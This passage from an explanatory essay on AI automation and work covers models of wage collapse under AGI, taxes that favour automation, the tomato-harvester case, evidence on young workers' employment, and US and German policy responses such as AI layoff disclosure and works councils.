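- 2r a year, if r is at most 9%
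- 2 × (18% − r) a year, if r is between 9% and 18%
- zero, after a fall to the machine's level, if r is above 18%

In the "business-as-usual" scenario, r is 1%, so wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation is good for workers until r reaches 9% and bad for them after that. The exact numbers mean little, because capital in this imaginary economy can grow by 18% a year, but the example shows why the same technology could raise wages or destroy them depending on how fast automation happens.

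If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, and machines pass it, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening over five years and over 20, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the five-year simulation, wages collapse after about three years. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but start to recover around the ninth year. In the first few years, a government couldn't easily tell this temporary slump from the permanent one.

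Nobody has measured how difficulty is distributed across human tasks, so the model can't be used to determine which scenario is right. Two of its extensions also change the wage predictions in opposite ways. In one, AI automates research as well as production, and technology may advance so fast that wages rise again even after full automation. In the other, production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall to the machine's level even when some tasks always need people.

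### Paying for a cushion

Korinek and Suh assume a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so when its wages collapse, it gets the money back as profits. Most real workers own little capital, so a wage collapse would be a disaster for them unless they received a share of the profits.

The profits would be large enough to compensate workers. In the last row of the table, capital earns 2.30 of the total output of 2.80. A tax of about 39% on that income would raise 0.90, enough to bring workers back to their original 1.40, if the tax did not reduce investment. Collecting it might be hard, since owners can move money abroad, and a country whose businesses rent all their AI from foreign companies would have much less to tax. Workers whom employers no longer needed could also no longer threaten to strike, and would depend on their votes to keep the payments coming.

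Retraining is more popular than income support, but it fits badly with certainty about AGI. A bookkeeper can retrain as an electrician if machines can do accounts but can't wire a house. If millions of office workers do the same, they push down electricians' pay. If machines can eventually do wiring too, the training is wasted. The surer a politician is that machines will do nearly everything, the more she should prefer income support to retraining.

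### The case for steering

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that companies are neglecting AI that would extend people's judgement, help them learn faster or create new tasks for them. A clinic, for example, could buy software that replaces the person who reads its scans, or software that lets a nurse make diagnoses that used to need a doctor. They blame badly aligned incentives, research that tends to continue along existing paths, and a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" among the people who build and buy AI.

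If developers who assume that AI's purpose is to replace workers build AI that does, belief in replacement would be partly self-fulfilling. At an event held by The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings, Simon Johnson said that the present path was "avoidable". Daron Acemoglu added that government alone could not change it.

Their best evidence that policy already influences the choice comes from taxes. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) compares US tax rates on wages with those on the returns from equipment, software and buildings. According to Brown's summary for MIT's business school, labour was taxed at an average of 25% over recent decades, while the rate on capital fell from about 15% in the 1990s to an average of 5% in the 2000s and 2010s.

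A simplified example shows how this could encourage wasteful automation. Suppose that, before tax, a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. If the company pays 25% tax on the worker and 5% on the machine, the worker costs it $125 and the machine $115.50. The company buys the machine, although the worker uses fewer resources. It would do so even if the machine cost $119 before tax.

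Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02%, or about six million jobs in a workforce of 150 million. More modest reforms, which would include a tax on automation, would raise it by 1.14% to 1.96%. These estimates come from a model and depend on its assumption that the last tasks companies automate save little money but displace many people.

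Critics dispute that assumption. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses supermarket self-checkouts to argue that the tax study overlooks the useful things cashiers can do once they no longer have to work the till. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, predicts in *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, that prediction holds while labour is scarce, because more capital then raises wages.

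The criticism is strongest against a tax on all equipment, which would raise the price of surgeons' instruments as well as robots. Taxing only automation would require officials to decide which machines replace people, and the same spreadsheet can replace one clerk and help another. Lower taxes on wages avoid both problems. Acemoglu and colleagues find that cutting labour taxes can raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and 2018 did. The government would have to replace the lost revenue, and taxing profits more would also make it less dependent on wages if AI drove them down.

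Other steering proposals leave more choices to officials. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) recommends concentrating on health care and education, directing research grants towards tools that help workers, and offering prizes modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Governments pay for much of health care and education, so they have more influence there as customers than in, say, advertising.

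AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans, counters that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs, and that no plan made in Washington can predict them. This is a good reason to distrust a grant committee that claims to know which software will help workers in ten years, but a weaker reason to keep a tax system that already favours one side of the choice.

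AGI would undermine most steering. Software that helps a nurse diagnose patients raises her value only while a machine can't do the rest of her job more cheaply. After that, a government that wanted to protect wages would have to reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They also simulate a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth, in a scenario where AGI is 20 years away. The government starts slowing automation in year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. Workers would probably do better if the government allowed that output and shared it.

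### The tomato harvester

The harvester that the farmworkers sued over is a useful case because the losses are easy to see and the technology alone did not decide the outcome. From the 1940s, researchers at the University of California designed the machine and bred tougher tomatoes that it would not crush. Farmers had little reason to buy it while they could hire Mexican workers cheaply under a government programme. Congress let that programme end in 1964, and within a few years machines harvested nearly all of California's canning tomatoes.

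Each machine cost more than $50,000, which favoured large farms. Langdon Winner reported that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the total harvest rose. He didn't think anyone had plotted against small farmers or farmworkers. Researchers and large growers had worked together for years on problems that mattered to growers, and the people who would lose their jobs had no say in the choice.

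In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that the return on the research would still have been very high even if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages, but they never were. In the lawsuit, filed in 1979, a judge ordered the university in 1987 to give more weight to small farmers' interests, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1989.

Even if someone would eventually have mechanised the tomato harvest, immigration law affected when it happened and public money affected how the machine was designed. Workers could still have been compensated, and could have been much better off even with the machine in use.

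### Forecasts of lost jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other researchers judged whether machines could do 70 occupations, and the pair then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. Three years later a study for the OECD put the American figure at 9%. It looked at the tasks that individual workers did, since people with the same job title often do different things.

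Ten years after Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, American unemployment was below 4%. They had estimated what machines could technically do and made no forecast of unemployment, so the low rate doesn't refute them. But it does show that a list of jobs machines could do is a poor guide to how many people will need help. An October 2025 report by Bernie Sanders's Senate staff has the same problem. The staff asked ChatGPT which jobs AI could replace and concluded that nearly 100 million could disappear within ten years.

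In May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Senator Josh Hawley later cited the same unemployment range as what "experts project". Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, though the forecast runs until May 2030.

### What has happened to young workers

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP's records up to June 2026 and find no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, they find that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers.

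The 19% gap is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%. Some of that fall could come from companies that stopped hiring but dismissed nobody.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published these findings in August 2025, they reported that the declines were in occupations where AI is more likely to automate work than augment it. If so, employment depends on how companies use AI as well as how capable it is, which supports steering. But "exposed" describes what AI could do in an occupation, and payroll records don't show why an employer hired fewer people.

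Remote work is the main rival explanation to AI. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI can often be done from home, so a study of AI exposure alone may attribute the effects of remote work to AI. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes separate research by the economist Joshua Mask that also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm from AI.

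The Stanford researchers disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern they found remains when they control for remote work and interest rates and when they exclude technology companies. The two explanations are hard to separate because so many jobs score high on both AI exposure and suitability for remote work. Jobs that score high on only one are the most informative. For example, AI could do part of a hotel receptionist's job, but nobody can do that job from home.

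Timing counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. The essay suggests that remote work made junior office jobs easier to automate by turning them into separate written tasks. But most of the shift to remote work was over by 2022, so it doesn't easily explain why Stanford's gap kept widening until June 2026. Remote work may have started the decline, and AI may now be adding to it.

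Policy depends partly on which explanation is right. If remote work is the cause, employers can fix the problem by organising office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* argues. Employers who are replacing juniors with AI have less reason to do that. In either case, young people lack a way to gain experience, so subsidised apprenticeships and first jobs would help.

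Employers' own explanations are even less reliable. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Those cuts were 21% of all the cuts the firm counted, but less than one American job in a thousand. Companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak. Yet New York began asking employers in 2025 to disclose on layoff notices whether automation was responsible, and a year later none had cited AI.

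These data measure the effects of much weaker systems, so they cannot show what AGI would do. They can be used to check claims about the present, including the claim that mass replacement of workers has already begun.

### Asking companies to report

American lawmakers disagree about how AI will affect jobs, but many want better information. In late 2025 Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large companies and federal agencies would have to report every quarter on layoffs and other displacement caused by AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results (Maruccia, *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*). Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. By early December, Congress had passed neither version.

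Warner also has a less strict bill with the Republican Ted Budd, under which companies would supply data voluntarily. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. A company that had replaced thousands of workers with AI would have good reason not to take part, so the figures could understate job losses.

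New York's experience suggests that compulsory reports can fail too. An employer often can't identify one cause for a layoff, and has little to gain by naming AI. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* reports that Warner, Hawley and seven other senators have also asked the government to add questions about AI to its regular surveys of households and employers. This method is more promising because statisticians could compare companies that adopted AI with similar companies that did not, instead of relying on the reasons employers give for layoffs.

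A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 requires employers to say when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff. Starting in January 2027, the notice must list the affected occupations, the functions being automated and the type of technology, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* adds that some employers will also have to report when they stop hiring because technology has reduced the need for staff. These reports could matter more than the layoff notices, because layoff counts leave out young people who never get a first job.

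Reporting is separate from cushioning and steering, but it can provide good data that would make either work better. It costs little and is worth having whether or not AGI comes.

### Cushions and steering in practice

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan predicts that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it. But it also tells the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people whom AI displaces, and to set up a hub to study AI's effect on work. It asks the Treasury to clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free, and it promotes apprenticeships for the electricians and technicians who build data centres. These measures are sensible if AI changes many jobs and eliminates some, but they would do little for workers in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

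Tax-free training makes investing in workers slightly cheaper. But in the same month as the plan, Trump signed a tax law that permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends $1 million on machines with a ten-year life can deduct all of it at once, instead of about $100,000 a year. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo wanted to reduce this kind of tax break. The government is therefore encouraging companies to invest in machines, whatever it expects AI to do.

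Congress has mostly considered ways to help workers through job losses. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills would create training programmes. In October 2026 the Democratic senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. His bill would cost little while unemployment stayed low, and it would also help in an ordinary recession, so it doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI. But a year of benefits would be too short for Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, in which wages stay low for several years, and it couldn't replace wages permanently.

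From July 2027, another of California's new employment laws will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, and the worker must receive written notice. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion.

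This law steers AI by reserving one decision for people, but a company can still replace a whole department with software as long as a human makes the decision. The law is meant to protect workers from errors and give them somebody to appeal to, which is valuable with or without AGI. But if automated systems become much more accurate than managers, the human check may become a formality.

Germany gives workers a say much earlier. Its employees can elect works councils, which employers must consult about new technology. A council can seek both a voice in the design and compensation, neither of which the people harmed by the harvester had. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. In companies with more than 20 employees, the council can also demand a "social plan", usually including severance pay, when the employer makes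 large cuts. If the two sides disagree, an arbitration board can impose a plan.

A German works council can delay redundancies but can't normally forbid them, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one. It also doesn't control every use of AI. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT voluntarily through their own accounts. The right to consultation would also lose force under AGI, since employers listen partly because they need their staff's cooperation. The right to compensation would still be enforceable, at least for people who already had jobs.

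Sanders goes furthest in both directions. In 2025 his staff proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reports that he has since introduced a bill to establish public ownership of AI, and proposed a moratorium on new data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Public ownership would share the profits much as a tax on capital would, and would become more valuable as AI takes over more work. The public would also share the losses if AI companies disappoint their investors. The shorter week would spread the remaining work among more people, which helps only while employers still want human labour.

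He also rejects the assumption that AGI is coming whatever Congress does. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, he warned that millions of jobs could be lost. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he plans in January to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence. If he thinks the ban could fail, he has good reason to propose ways to share AI's profits as well.
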